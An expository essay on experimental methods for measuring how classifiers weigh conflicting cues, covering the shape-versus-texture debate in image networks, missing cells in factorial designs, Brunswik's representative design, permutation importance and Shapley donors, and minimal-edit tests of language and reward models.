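The best-supported claim is that many audio models released up to 2025 followed emotional words much more than emotional tone, even when told to judge only the tone. The evidence comes from experiments that crossed the same sentences with several voices, so differences between corpora can't explain it. The size of the effect when words and tone are equally clear is still uncertain. To make them equally clear, an experimenter would first have to measure how well models recognise each tone without intelligible words. One way to remove the words is to filter out the higher frequencies,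 which leaves the melody of speech. Corrêa and colleagues cite earlier work that used such filtering to study spoken question answering, not emotion.

Billa's control also supports a narrower claim about written text, that at least two models gave a written statement more weight than the same statement in speech. This gap may be closing. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) took spoken conversations in ten languages and replaced the earlier turns, the latest turn or both with transcripts. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points:

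| Replaced with text | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.8 Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns | +5.7 | +3.2 | −0.2 |
| Latest turn | +2.8 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Both | +6.4 | +4.4 | −1.4 |
| Interaction | −2.1 | +0.4 | −1.2 |

Qwen3.8 Omni did no better when given text instead of speech. The speech and text agreed, so this experiment does not show which one the model would follow if they conflicted.

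Audio models can do more than transcribe. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni both recognised some emotions in neutrally worded sentences. With one set of instructions, GPT-audio's accuracy on acted speech was 81% from the transcript alone and 91% when it also received the recording. But models do not always use tone well. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) tests whether models use vocal evidence when they evaluate responses. In paired comparisons without a transcript, Gemini 3 Pro scored 55.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 53.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

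## Image classifiers given conflicting shape and texture

Unlike a voice and a face, the shape and texture of an object in a photograph share the same pixels. A zebra's stripes are part of its texture, but each stripe also has edges, and the way the stripes curve around the body helps show its shape. To change the texture and keep the shape, an experimenter has to assume which of these features belong to texture and which to shape.

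The assumption is easier to defend when the experimenter has built the object. *From Images to 3D Shape Attributes* (2016) describes computer-generated objects that combine the outline of a sphere with the shading of a cube, or the reverse. When a network judged how flat the objects' surfaces were, both cues affected its output, but shading had a much larger effect. Outline and surface can't be set independently in a photograph, so researchers need an editing method to separate the cues.

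### The conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) asked whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard image classifiers, recognise objects by shape or by texture. They defined shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. They defined texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture crammed with bottles counts as a texture even though a single bottle is an object.

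Geirhos and colleagues first tried removing texture. The networks were much worse than people at naming black silhouettes and line drawings, but this could have been because such pictures look very different from the photographs the networks were trained on. The researchers therefore made images in which shape and texture conflicted. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph a tabby cat with 71% confidence and the repainted one an Indian elephant with 64%.

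The full test used 160 objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, from 16 categories such as cats, clocks and trucks. All four networks under test could classify every one of these source pictures. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The summary measure is the *shape bias*:

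shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that name neither category do not count. The results were as follows:

| Classifier | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 |

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture, while people favour shape. They then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. This network's shape bias was 81%, which suggests that the texture bias comes from the training images rather than the network's design.

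This became the usual account of how CNNs classify images. Researchers still compare models on such images, as in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), but later work disputes both what the images contain and what the score means.

### What the conflict images contain

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original paper in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the transferred "texture" also carries colour and pieces of contour, and that it covers the background as well as the object, so the texture category gets more of the picture. They also suspect that the icons, which showed the outline of each object, made people more likely to choose the shape category.

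The objection about the background has good support. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, and the networks' texture bias was weaker. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that, in a similar test, masking the texture outside the object raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did. The effect of the icons is harder to assess. People told to answer by texture still often chose the shape, but they were clicking on the same icons.

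Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested whether conflict images keep shape and texture separate. If the images preserved shape faithfully, the categories whose shapes networks recognise best in them should also be the easiest to recognise as silhouettes and as line drawings. Shape accuracy on the conflict images correlated mainly with accuracy on line drawings. Texture accuracy also correlated with accuracy on pure shapes, which suggests that some shape information was transferred along with the texture.

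The cues are also unequal in strength. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in conflict images, and the participants got 78% of the shapes right but 42% of the textures. Participants in the original study had recognised nearly all the textures when they saw them alone, so the textures became hard to identify only when combined with another object's shape. The 95.9% figure for people may therefore be partly due to textures they couldn't identify. Geirhos and colleagues had tested each cue separately in the source pictures, but not as it appeared after editing.

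Kim and colleagues also object that the test uses only 1,280 of the 7,680 possible pairings of an object with a texture, and uses some source pictures more than others. Because every pairing of categories has five images, this is less of a concern than the small number of source textures. Each category has only three, and each texture appears in about 27 images on average, so one untypical photograph of clocks could distort the results for the whole category.

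Geirhos and colleagues left 80 of the 1,280 images out of the bias calculation because their shape and texture come from the same category and so do not conflict. These images are in effect same-class swaps, so they could show how much harm the style transfer does by itself.

### What the shape-bias ratio hides

A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%. Kim and colleagues point out that a network that identifies them in 80% and 20% has the same shape bias, though it recognises both cues ten times as often. The ratio can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising texture but no better at recognising shape.

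Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand tiny changes to an image that are designed to fool it. Kim and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 with a strong form of this training had a shape bias of 74% on the conflict images, compared with 22% for an ordinary one. But when they showed the networks each cue by itself, the adversarially trained one was worse at recognising both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.43 for shape and 0.50 for texture, against 0.56 and 0.57 for the ordinary network. Someone who saw only the shape bias might have thought the training had made the network better at recognising shapes.

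Kim and colleagues also criticise the scoring for restricting the possible answers. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, but "rabbit" is not a permitted category, the test credits the network with recognising a cat. With all of ImageNet's labels available, CNNs on average named the shape's category for 4% of the conflict images and the texture's for 21%, so about three-quarters of their answers matched neither.

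The restriction therefore makes the networks appear to recognise far more than they do, but it has less effect on whether they appear to favour shape or texture. Allowing all the labels lowers ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 19%, and shape bias changes by less than 7 points for each of the 14 CNNs that Kim and colleagues list. People also had only 16 answers to choose from, so lifting the restriction for networks alone would make the comparison with people less fair.

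### Preferring a cue and relying on it

Burgert and colleagues' main objection would apply even if the conflict images were perfect. They distinguish a classifier's *preference*, the cue it follows when cues disagree, from its *reliance*, how much worse it classifies ordinary images when a cue is missing. A classifier may follow a cue in conflict images because the cue is conspicuous, even if it could classify ordinary images well without that cue.

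For example, suppose a classifier chooses between "cat" and "elephant" by adding up evidence. In a photograph of a cat, the shape contributes 2 to the log-odds of "cat" and the texture contributes 3:

| Image | Log-odds of "cat" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5 | cat |
| Cat's shape, elephant's texture | −1 | elephant |
| Cat's shape, no texture | 2 | cat |
| Cat's texture, no shape | 3 | cat |
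| Neither | 0 | undecided |

If the classifier treats elephants the same way, its shape bias is 0%, the strongest possible preference for texture. Yet removing either texture or shape alone changes none of its answers. Judged by accuracy, it relies on neither cue, although it would be guessing if both were removed. The original claim about texture and the reply to it could therefore both be right about the same network.

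### Suppressing one cue at a time

To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue in ordinary photographs and recorded how much accuracy survived. They used two transformations for each cue:

- *Shape*: cut the picture into a grid of squares, then either shuffle the squares or rotate each one in place.
- *Texture*: smooth away fine detail, either with a bilateral filter, which preserves strong edges, or with a Gaussian blur, which softens everything.
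- *Colour*: convert the picture to greyscale or shuffle its colour channels.

Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. Burgert and colleagues treated a 3×3 shuffle as suppressing global shape, such as an object's outline, and a 6×6 shuffle as suppressing local shape, such as its parts. They used the bilateral filter to suppress texture and greyscale to suppress colour. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, then picked a category from an alphabetical list, which showed names instead of icons, or pressed a button marked "not clear".

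The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer CNN, and CLIP is a vision transformer, a different type of network, trained on captioned pictures.

| Classifier | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
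| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was suppressed but only 28% when local shape was. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mostly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. They found that suppressing local shape reduced accuracy more than suppressing texture in 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

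Comparisons down a column of the table are sound because every classifier received the same pictures. They show that better training more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 kept after the 6×6 shuffle, and that CLIP came closest to people. The main conclusion depends on a comparison along a row, between two different kinds of damage, which is much less reliable.

Burgert and colleagues found that a bilateral filter almost identical to the one in their experiment left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The greater loss from shuffling may only mean that they suppressed shape more thoroughly than texture.

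Shuffling also leaves visible lines between the squares. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the lines from shuffled pictures onto unshuffled ones. With an 8×8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% after a real shuffle. As Burgert and colleagues say, the lines do not explain the whole drop in score, but they could explain about half of it for this network.

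Part of the dispute is about which details to call shape and which to call texture. A 6×6 grid cuts these pictures into squares about 37 pixels wide, large enough to hold an eye or part of a wheel. Burgert and colleagues count such details as local shape, and suggest that classifiers' reliance on them may explain the earlier results. Geirhos and colleagues used a definition of texture that can include small shapes if they repeat, as the bottles do.

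The two studies' results also appear to conflict on images without a contrary label. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the textures in ImageNet with the styles of paintings, an ordinary ResNet-50's top-five accuracy fell from 92.9% to 16.4%. Smoothing the texture did far less harm in Burgert and colleagues' experiment. Their task was easier because it had only 16 categories, but a foreign texture may also mislead a network in a way that a faint one does not, just as a wrong question misled reward models more than a missing one.

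### Matching the strength of the suppressions

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two kinds of damage on one scale. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculated how far apart the categories were, compared with the spread within each category. Their index is the proportional fall in this ratio:

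index = 1 − (ratio after suppression / ratio for the original pictures)

If the ratio falls from 4 to 3, for instance, the index is 0.25. They blurred pictures to suppress texture and warped them to suppress shape, at many strengths, and compared accuracy where blurring and warping had similar index values. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. This suggests that the networks relied more on texture, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

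The matching may not have caused the reversal. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping, which avoids the lines between squares. At the fixed settings they tried before matching, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping. Blurring also weakened the edges that define shape, so some of the loss they attribute to texture may come from damage to shape. They used their index to equalise damage to hand-designed features, but a network may use information that those features miss.

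I would not draw a general ranking of the cues from either study, because which cue seems to matter more depends on how the experimenter removes it.

### Showing each cue by itself

Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS to replace the conflict test. Each of its 6,000 images carries only one cue. Ten of its 20 categories, such as hourglasses and iPods, have distinctive shapes, and the other ten, such as strawberries and cheetahs, have distinctive textures. To make a shape image, they blurred away the object's surface detail and traced its contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them.

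People found these cues much clearer than those in the conflict images. Agreement in the table is Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they agree perfectly:

| Images | Cue | Correct answers (%) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict test | Shape | 78 | 0.73 |
| Conflict test | Texture | 42 | 0.29 |
| REFINED-BIAS | Shape | 99 | 0.98 |
| REFINED-BIAS | Texture | 87 | 0.80 |

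The new metric uses the network's ranking of all possible labels. An image scores 1 if the correct label comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. The average over the shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity. If the correct labels for three images come first, second and fourth, the sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or 0.58. Kim and colleagues also calculate a preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. They report both sensitivities beside it, so readers can now tell a weak network from a strong one.

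Kim and colleagues criticise Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for low-level texture and for still relying on ratios. The second criticism is weak, because Burgert and colleagues report a separate figure for each cue, along with accuracy on the original photographs. Kim and colleagues also report that the suppression test did not show a shift towards shape in networks whose training should have produced one. This result counts against the test only if the training worked as intended, which is what the test is meant to check.

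REFINED-BIAS measures shape on hourglasses and texture on strawberries, so comparing the two sensitivities also means comparing different objects. Its results also depend heavily on the choice of categories. When Kim and colleagues used less distinctive ones, none of the four kinds of training that should promote shape had a significant effect on preference.

Because the test has no conflicting images, it can't show which cue a network would follow when shape and texture disagree. An ordinary ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to the two cues by this measure (0.56 and 0.57), yet on the original test, 78% of its shape-or-texture answers matched the texture.

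### Crossing shape suppression with texture suppression

Suppressing one cue at a time can't reveal how a network uses the two together. Here are three imaginary networks, with accuracy in per cent:

| How the network uses the cues | Both intact | Shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Both suppressed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute separately | 95 | 70 | 70 | 45 | 0 |
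| Either can stand in for the other | 95 | 70 | 70 | 10 | −35 |
| They help mostly in combination | 95 | 70 | 70 | 65 | +20 |

Suppressing one cue at a time gives the same results for all three networks, which differ only when both cues are suppressed. In the second network, each cue compensates for the loss of the other, so performance drops severely when both are lost. In the third, losing one cue already makes the other mostly useless, so losing both does little further harm.

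An experiment to measure this interaction could go as follows:

1. Choose photographs without consulting the networks under test. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Such pictures may contain several good cues, which would make the loss of any one look harmless.
2. Prepare every photograph with no, mild and strong suppression of each cue. Crossing the three levels of shape with the three of texture gives nine cells. Leave the colour alone.
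3. Smooth the picture before shuffling it. Smoothing afterwards would soften the lines between the squares, so the texture treatment would also repair some of the damage from the shape treatment and create a false interaction.
4. Draw the same grid lines on the unshuffled pictures, so that the lines are present in every cell.
5. Measure the remaining shape and texture in each cell, to check that suppressing one cue has not changed how much of the other survives.
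6. Record the log-odds of the correct category as well as accuracy, because the interaction depends on the scale.
7. Repeat the experiment with a different pair of transformations, such as warping and blurring. An interaction that appears with only one pair may come from the editing.

This design avoids part of the problem behind the disagreement between Burgert and Jiang. An experimenter can test whether the effect of one cue depends on the other by applying each suppression consistently, without making the two equally strong, as a claim that one cue matters more would require. The size of the interaction will still depend on the strengths chosen.

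Adding textures from other categories would measure preference on the same photographs:

| | Own category's texture | Texture suppressed | Another category's texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape intact | Both cues agree | Shape alone | Conflict |
| Shape suppressed | Texture alone | Neither cue | Contrary texture alone |

The textures in the first column should be same-class swaps.

The nearest existing experiment is by Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They laid artificial textures over small photographs from ten categories, with one texture assigned to each category. They then trained simple classifiers on features from existing networks and on raw pixels, and varied how often the texture matched the object during training. The table gives average results in per cent:

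| Training images with matching texture | Correct, cues match | Correct, cues conflict | Followed texture, cues conflict | Correct, texture removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.9 | 56.9 | 4.9 | 65.9 |
| 75 | 91.3 | 44.9 | 29.3 | 62.7 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 11.4 | 85.5 | 35.6 |

The middle row shows why it helps to test conflicting and suppressed textures in one experiment. Classifiers trained with 75% matching textures could still recognise objects without the texture almost as well as those trained with 10%. But a conflicting texture lowered their accuracy by 18 points compared with no texture, twice the drop for the 10% group. They had learned to give weight to the texture but had kept most of their ability to recognise objects without it. The classifiers in the bottom row followed the texture and were also poor at recognising objects without it.

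Park and colleagues also tested images with the object suppressed, but not with both cues suppressed, so the interaction between the two suppressions can't be estimated from their results. Their textures were separate layers, which makes the cues much easier to isolate than the stripes and outline of a real zebra.

Burgert and colleagues suppressed shape and texture together in a supplementary experiment on ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 lost nearly all its accuracy when little but colour remained. Together with the results for the original pictures and for suppressing each cue alone, this appears to fill all four cells of a two-by-two design, but they reported only curves and a ranking of the cues, not the interaction between shape and texture. Data from the milder suppressions would be the most informative, because accuracy near chance has little room to fall further.

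## Inputs whose parts cannot be freely recombined

An experimenter can paint an elephant's skin onto the outline of a cat, but a conversation is harder to take apart. People write replies for particular messages, and a reply may make no sense after a different one. Four obstacles can prevent a full crossing:

- *One segment responds to another.* A customer writes that a parcel arrived broken, and the shop assistant replies, "I'll send you a new one today." A classifier judges whether the assistant was helpful. Replacing the complaint with a question about passwords changes what the customer wanted, but it also makes the reply irrelevant.
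- *One segment's meaning depends on another.* "Yes, both of them" means one thing after "Did you feed the cats?" and another after "Did you break the windows?" The words are the same in both cells, but the cue is not. In a contract, changing the name in the first clause changes who "the Supplier" is in all the others.
- *The combination is impossible.* Swapping dates between personnel files can produce someone who finished school before being born. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give this example, along with children who have retired.
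- *The combination is possible but unlike anything in training.* A judge could write a ruling in rhyming verse, and a lawyer could follow it. A classifier trained on ordinary rulings might respond to it in a way that reveals little about how it reads the others. It might even stop combining the segments, like the listeners who noticed that a voice and a face did not match.

A single swap can cause several of these problems, and they can go unnoticed because the classifier returns an output for almost any text. The experimenter can check the output for an unfamiliar input against the correct answer, but an impossible input may not have a correct answer.

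### What a missing cell costs

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a conversation needs a manager's attention. Segment A is the customer's message, either a complaint (level 1) or a question about opening hours (level 0). Segment B is the assistant's reply, either a long apology (level 1) or a brief thank-you (level 0). A thank-you can follow either message, but nobody apologises at length for being asked about opening hours. The experimenter has these averages:

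| | Long apology | Brief thank-you |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Question | unknown | 0.1 |

The interaction is 0.9 − 0.4 − y₀₁ + 0.1, or 0.6 − y₀₁, where y₀₁ is the missing average. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, so the interaction can be anything from −0.4 to 0.6:

| If the missing average is | Interaction | Main effect of the message | Main effect of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
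| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Both main effects are positive whatever the missing value is. But the experimenter can't tell which segment has the larger effect, or whether the two reinforce each other or overlap. The problem is worse in log-odds, because neither the missing value nor the interaction has an upper or lower limit.

More congruent examples would not narrow the range for the interaction, which would still be a full point wide. Ten thousand complaints followed by apologies would fix the 0.9 to within about 0.006, but they contain no information about apologies that follow a question. A statistical model without an interaction term fills that gap with 0.6 because it assumes the interaction is zero, and the data neither support nor contradict that assumption.

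The experimenter could type in a question about opening hours followed by a long apology. If the classifier returned 0.7, the interaction would be −0.1. Researchers disagree about whether such a number is useful for understanding real conversations.

### The case for sampling real situations

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that experiments should preserve the combinations of variables that occur in life. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) objected that laboratories artificially link variables or separate them. For example, if two lines are the same distance from an observer, the longer line also makes the longer image on the retina, so the experiment can't show which length the observer is judging. In another experiment, people judged soldiers' personalities from photographs in which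 all the soldiers wore the same clothes. This stopped clothing from influencing the judgements, but also removed whatever it normally reveals about a person. A factorial design likewise removes any correlation between the variables it crosses.

Hoffrage and Hertwig, in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, explain why Brunswik thought that breaking the connection between cues would distort an experiment's results. No cue is always present, so people learn to substitute one cue for another that usually accompanies it. An experiment that breaks this connection may disrupt the process it is meant to study.

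Brunswik instead sampled situations as they occur. In the early 1940s, he arranged for a graduate student to be interrupted at intervals during her day, on the street, on campus and at home. Each time, she estimated the size of whichever object was most conspicuous to her. With situations sampled this way, researchers can try to separate the variables using statistics instead of controlled combinations.

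Brunswik himself ran into the missing-cell problem in a 1937 experiment with a colleague named Reiter. They drew simple faces with three levels each of eye separation, forehead height and mouth height. The nose had two properties, which they called "saddle" and "tip", also with three levels each. They left out two of the nine possible noses because these looked so grotesque that they feared people would stop taking the task seriously. The other seven noses gave 189 faces, which ten adults ranked on seven qualities, such as intelligence and likability.

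A later analysis of the intelligence rankings found significant main effects for both nose properties but could not test their interaction. This omission matters because some of the other features did interact. The face that combined all the features that had looked most intelligent on average ranked only 25th.

Some evidence suggests that results from artificial combinations do not carry over to real ones. Brunswik describes a 1939 study by Samuels, who asked 247 students to compare pairs of these drawn faces. Their choices agreed with the original rankings 88% of the time. With photographs of people who closely resembled the drawings, agreement fell to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. However, each drawing had only one matching photograph, so some of the fall may be due to those particular people.

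Hoffrage and Hertwig also describe an experiment in which livestock experts judged the breeding quality of pigs. The experts' judgements appeared to depend on nine to eleven cues when the pigs were hypothetical, with characteristics the experimenters had combined systematically, but on fewer than three when the experts saw photographs of real pigs. The artificial combinations may have made the experts attend to more cues. But the figures count only statistically significant cues, and the test with photographs used only eight pigs, so it could easily have missed cues that the experts used. Hoffrage and Hertwig report mixed results across several such comparisons, with some researchers finding no difference between representative and unrepresentative cases.

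Another difficulty is deciding what the sample should represent. A classifier of customer messages may receive mostly complaints in January and mostly questions in June. Representative samples from the two months can give different answers.

### Shuffling and extrapolation

Statisticians have had a similar argument about *permutation importance*, a common way to measure how much a model depends on one feature of its input. The method randomly shuffles that feature's values among the examples and measures how much the model's error rises.

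Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that shuffling is misleading when features are correlated. If a model receives both sex and pregnancy status, for example, shuffling tests it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The model must then extrapolate, making predictions where it had little or no training data. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) published the argument as *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*.

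One of their simulations shows how this happens. They generated 200 examples with two features that had a correlation of 0.9, of which only the first affected the outcome. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Where there was data, the forest's predictions followed the first feature. But almost no examples had one feature high and the other low. For such inputs, some trees predicted the average outcome of the examples where both features were high, and others predicted the average where both were low. The forest's output there depended on both features, so shuffling made the irrelevant second feature appear important.

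Another simulation had ten features with known effects, two of them correlated. With random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same effect, and often above one whose effect was 20% larger. With a linear model, it ranked all the features correctly, because such a model extends the same straight-line relationship beyond the data. Shuffling therefore gives misleading rankings when features are correlated and the model is flexible.

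The forest's output does change with the useless feature at the unusual inputs, and shuffling measures that change correctly. The result is misleading only if the experimenter uses it to judge how the forest handles ordinary inputs, or which features matter in the world.

Hooker and Mentch recommend several alternatives, including shuffling a feature and training a new model on the shuffled data. They tried this on a model that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important when they shuffled it without retraining but quite unimportant when they retrained, presumably because other features, such as the season, carry much of the same information. Like a partial-input baseline, retraining does not show whether the original model uses the feature.

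### The causal case for unrealistic inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend changing a feature even if its new value would not normally occur with the others. They distinguish the characteristics of a person or object from the values entered into a program. Someone can enter any combination of values, although the real characteristics constrain one another. The program's output depends only on the entered values, so an experimenter who wants to know what causes the output can change one value and leave the others alone.

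Janzing and colleagues criticize the theory behind SHAP, a popular program that explains predictions with Shapley values. To find the effect of knowing some features, SHAP must fill in values for the rest. Its creators said that these values should come only from examples consistent with the known features, but because this is hard to calculate, they drew them from all the examples as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is actually the right method, and that attempts to improve it made it worse.

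Their proof is an example with two yes-or-no features that always agree, each being 1 half the time and 0 half the time. The classifier outputs the first feature and ignores the second, so its average output is ½. Now take an input in which both are 1, and ask how much credit the second feature deserves:

1. Fix the second feature at 1 and fill in the first from a donor.
2. If only plausible donors are allowed, the first feature must also be 1. The output is 1, which is ½ above average.
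3. If all donors are allowed, the first feature is 1 half the time and 0 half the time. The output averages ½, so there is no change.
4. Fix the first feature at 1 as well. The second now makes no difference by either method.
5. Average the changes from the two stages. Plausible donors give the second feature a credit of ¼, and all donors give it zero.

So restricting the donors gives credit to a feature that the classifier never uses.

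### Averaging over all donors or only plausible ones

The same calculation for two other classifiers shows that each method can give wrong results. One classifier follows the second feature. The other, a simplified version of the random forest, outputs ½ whenever the features conflict. All three classifiers give the same output when the features agree.

| Classifier | Credit to first and second features, all donors | Credit to first and second features, plausible donors |
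|---|---|---|
| Follows the first feature | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |
| Follows the second feature | 0 and ½ | ¼ and ¼ |
| Outputs ½ in a conflict | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |

Using only plausible donors can't distinguish the three classifiers because these donors never produce a conflict, which was also the problem with the congruent reviews. Using all donors does distinguish them, but only by their behaviour on inputs that never occur. If the ½ in the bottom row is an accident of extrapolation, as it was for the forest, an equal division of credit is little evidence of how the classifier handles normal inputs.

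Using only plausible donors can also hide a feature that the classifier uses. If the two features always agree and the experimenter shuffles the first only among examples with the same value of the second, the first feature's values never change. Its permutation importance is then zero, even for the classifier that follows it. The problem is less severe when the features sometimes disagree, because some plausible donors then supply a conflicting value.

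Borgonovo and colleagues show mathematically that restricted and unrestricted shuffling measure different quantities, even for a model that predicts perfectly, so the choice between them depends on the question being asked and not just on accuracy. Drawing replacements from all donors suits a tester who wants to know what the program would do if someone, such as an attacker who can type anything, changed one field. Using only plausible donors suits a company that wants to know how much a segment adds on the messages it normally receives. EMAP uses every pairing of text and image, so it suits the tester's purpose. Reporting both figures shows how much of an effect comes from unlikely combinations.

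### Minimal edits and plausible donors

A minimal edit changes as few words as possible, so the rest of the input still makes sense. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, used minimal edits to test how language models respond to race and gender. They made 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in a word or phrase, such as "black" or "white", and any grammar that had to change with it. Another language model then labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, as it should for a request to list notable female or male filmmakers but not for cooking instructions. The model also marked pairs in which one version was factually impossible. This left 1,737 pairs in which both prompts should get the same answer.

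Such an experiment measures the effect of the edited words. It does not show how a model would respond to a name or dialect that suggests the same group. When the original prompt did not mention race or gender, the researchers added a short description. People seldom mention their race when asking how to cook something, so even a minimal edit can produce an unusual input.

Plausible donors allow larger changes. In text, the experimenter might replace a complaint about a broken parcel with a complaint about a broken lamp, since "I'll send you a new one today" answers both. For numerical features, Borgonovo and colleagues propose a procedure that can be summarised in four steps:

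1. Rank the values of each feature and replace them with the corresponding values on a bell curve.
2. Predict the feature under study from all the others.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the examples, and add each one to its new example's prediction.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

The new values stay within the feature's observed range and usually fit the rest of the example. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new values follow the same distribution as the originals if a bell-curve model describes how the features are related. The resulting figure measures only the information that a feature adds to the others, so a feature the classifier relies on heavily may still get a low figure if the others predict most of its values.

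### Regenerating the reply and restricting the comparison

When one segment responds to another, the experimenter can change the first and have someone rewrite the second to match, so that each conversation is natural. In the manager example, changing a question and its thank-you into a complaint and its apology raises the output from 0.1 to 0.9. This total effect of 0.8 can be measured without the missing cell, and it may be all that a company needs to know.

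But the total does not show how much each segment contributed. If the experimenter changes the message first, that adds 0.3, and changing the reply then adds the other 0.5. In the opposite order, the contributions depend on the missing cell. Regenerating the reply can also change its length or style, so the experimenter should collect several replies to each message.

Another option is to analyse only the levels that can be fully crossed. Brunswik's nine noses form a three-by-three table, and the two that he left out occupy opposite corners. Two complete two-by-two blocks remain, and the usual formula gives an interaction for each. These interactions could be used to judge whether saddle and tip interact for the less extreme noses, but not for the two missing ones. An experimenter with the customer messages could likewise replace the long apology with "Sorry for the slow reply", which can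 follow either a complaint or a question, but the conclusion would then apply only to mild apologies.

### Bounds and naturally occurring conflicts

If the missing cell is essential, the experimenter can report the range of possible results and try to narrow it with stated assumptions. Suppose neither an apology nor a complaint ever lowers the classifier's output. The missing average must then be at least 0.1, the output for a question with a thank-you, and at most 0.9, the output for a complaint with an apology. The interaction now lies between −0.3 and 0.5.

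A nearby cell can narrow the range further. If a question followed by a mild apology scores 0.3, and a stronger apology never scores lower than a mild one, the upper limit on the interaction falls to 0.3. The experimenter can check whether these assumptions hold for other messages. If they do, the range is more credible, but it still includes zero, so the data do not show whether the segments interact.

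An experimenter can avoid invented inputs by using naturally occurring conflicts. Jing and Laban's measure of disagreement between words and voice is one way to find them. But the experimenter has not controlled what else differs between these inputs. A customer who writes a polite complaint may also be older, or may be writing about a cheaper product.

Conflicts may also be rare. If two cues agree in 95% of messages, a sample of 1,000 contains about 50 conflicts, or 25 of each kind if they are evenly divided. An approval rate near one half would then have a standard error of 0.10 in each incongruent cell. Natural conflicts are therefore best used to check whether an effect found in constructed inputs also appears in real ones.

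### Scoring the same response under two prompts

Demir and colleagues used their pairs of prompts to test an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The reward model scored every response twice, once with the prompt it answered and once with the other prompt in the pair.

This design combines several of the remedies. The minimal edit keeps the response relevant to both prompts, and each version of the prompt has responses of its own. The researchers used only prompt pairs that should get the same answer, and analyzed only responses that an automatic swap of racial or gendered words would leave unchanged, so the scored text was identical under both prompts.

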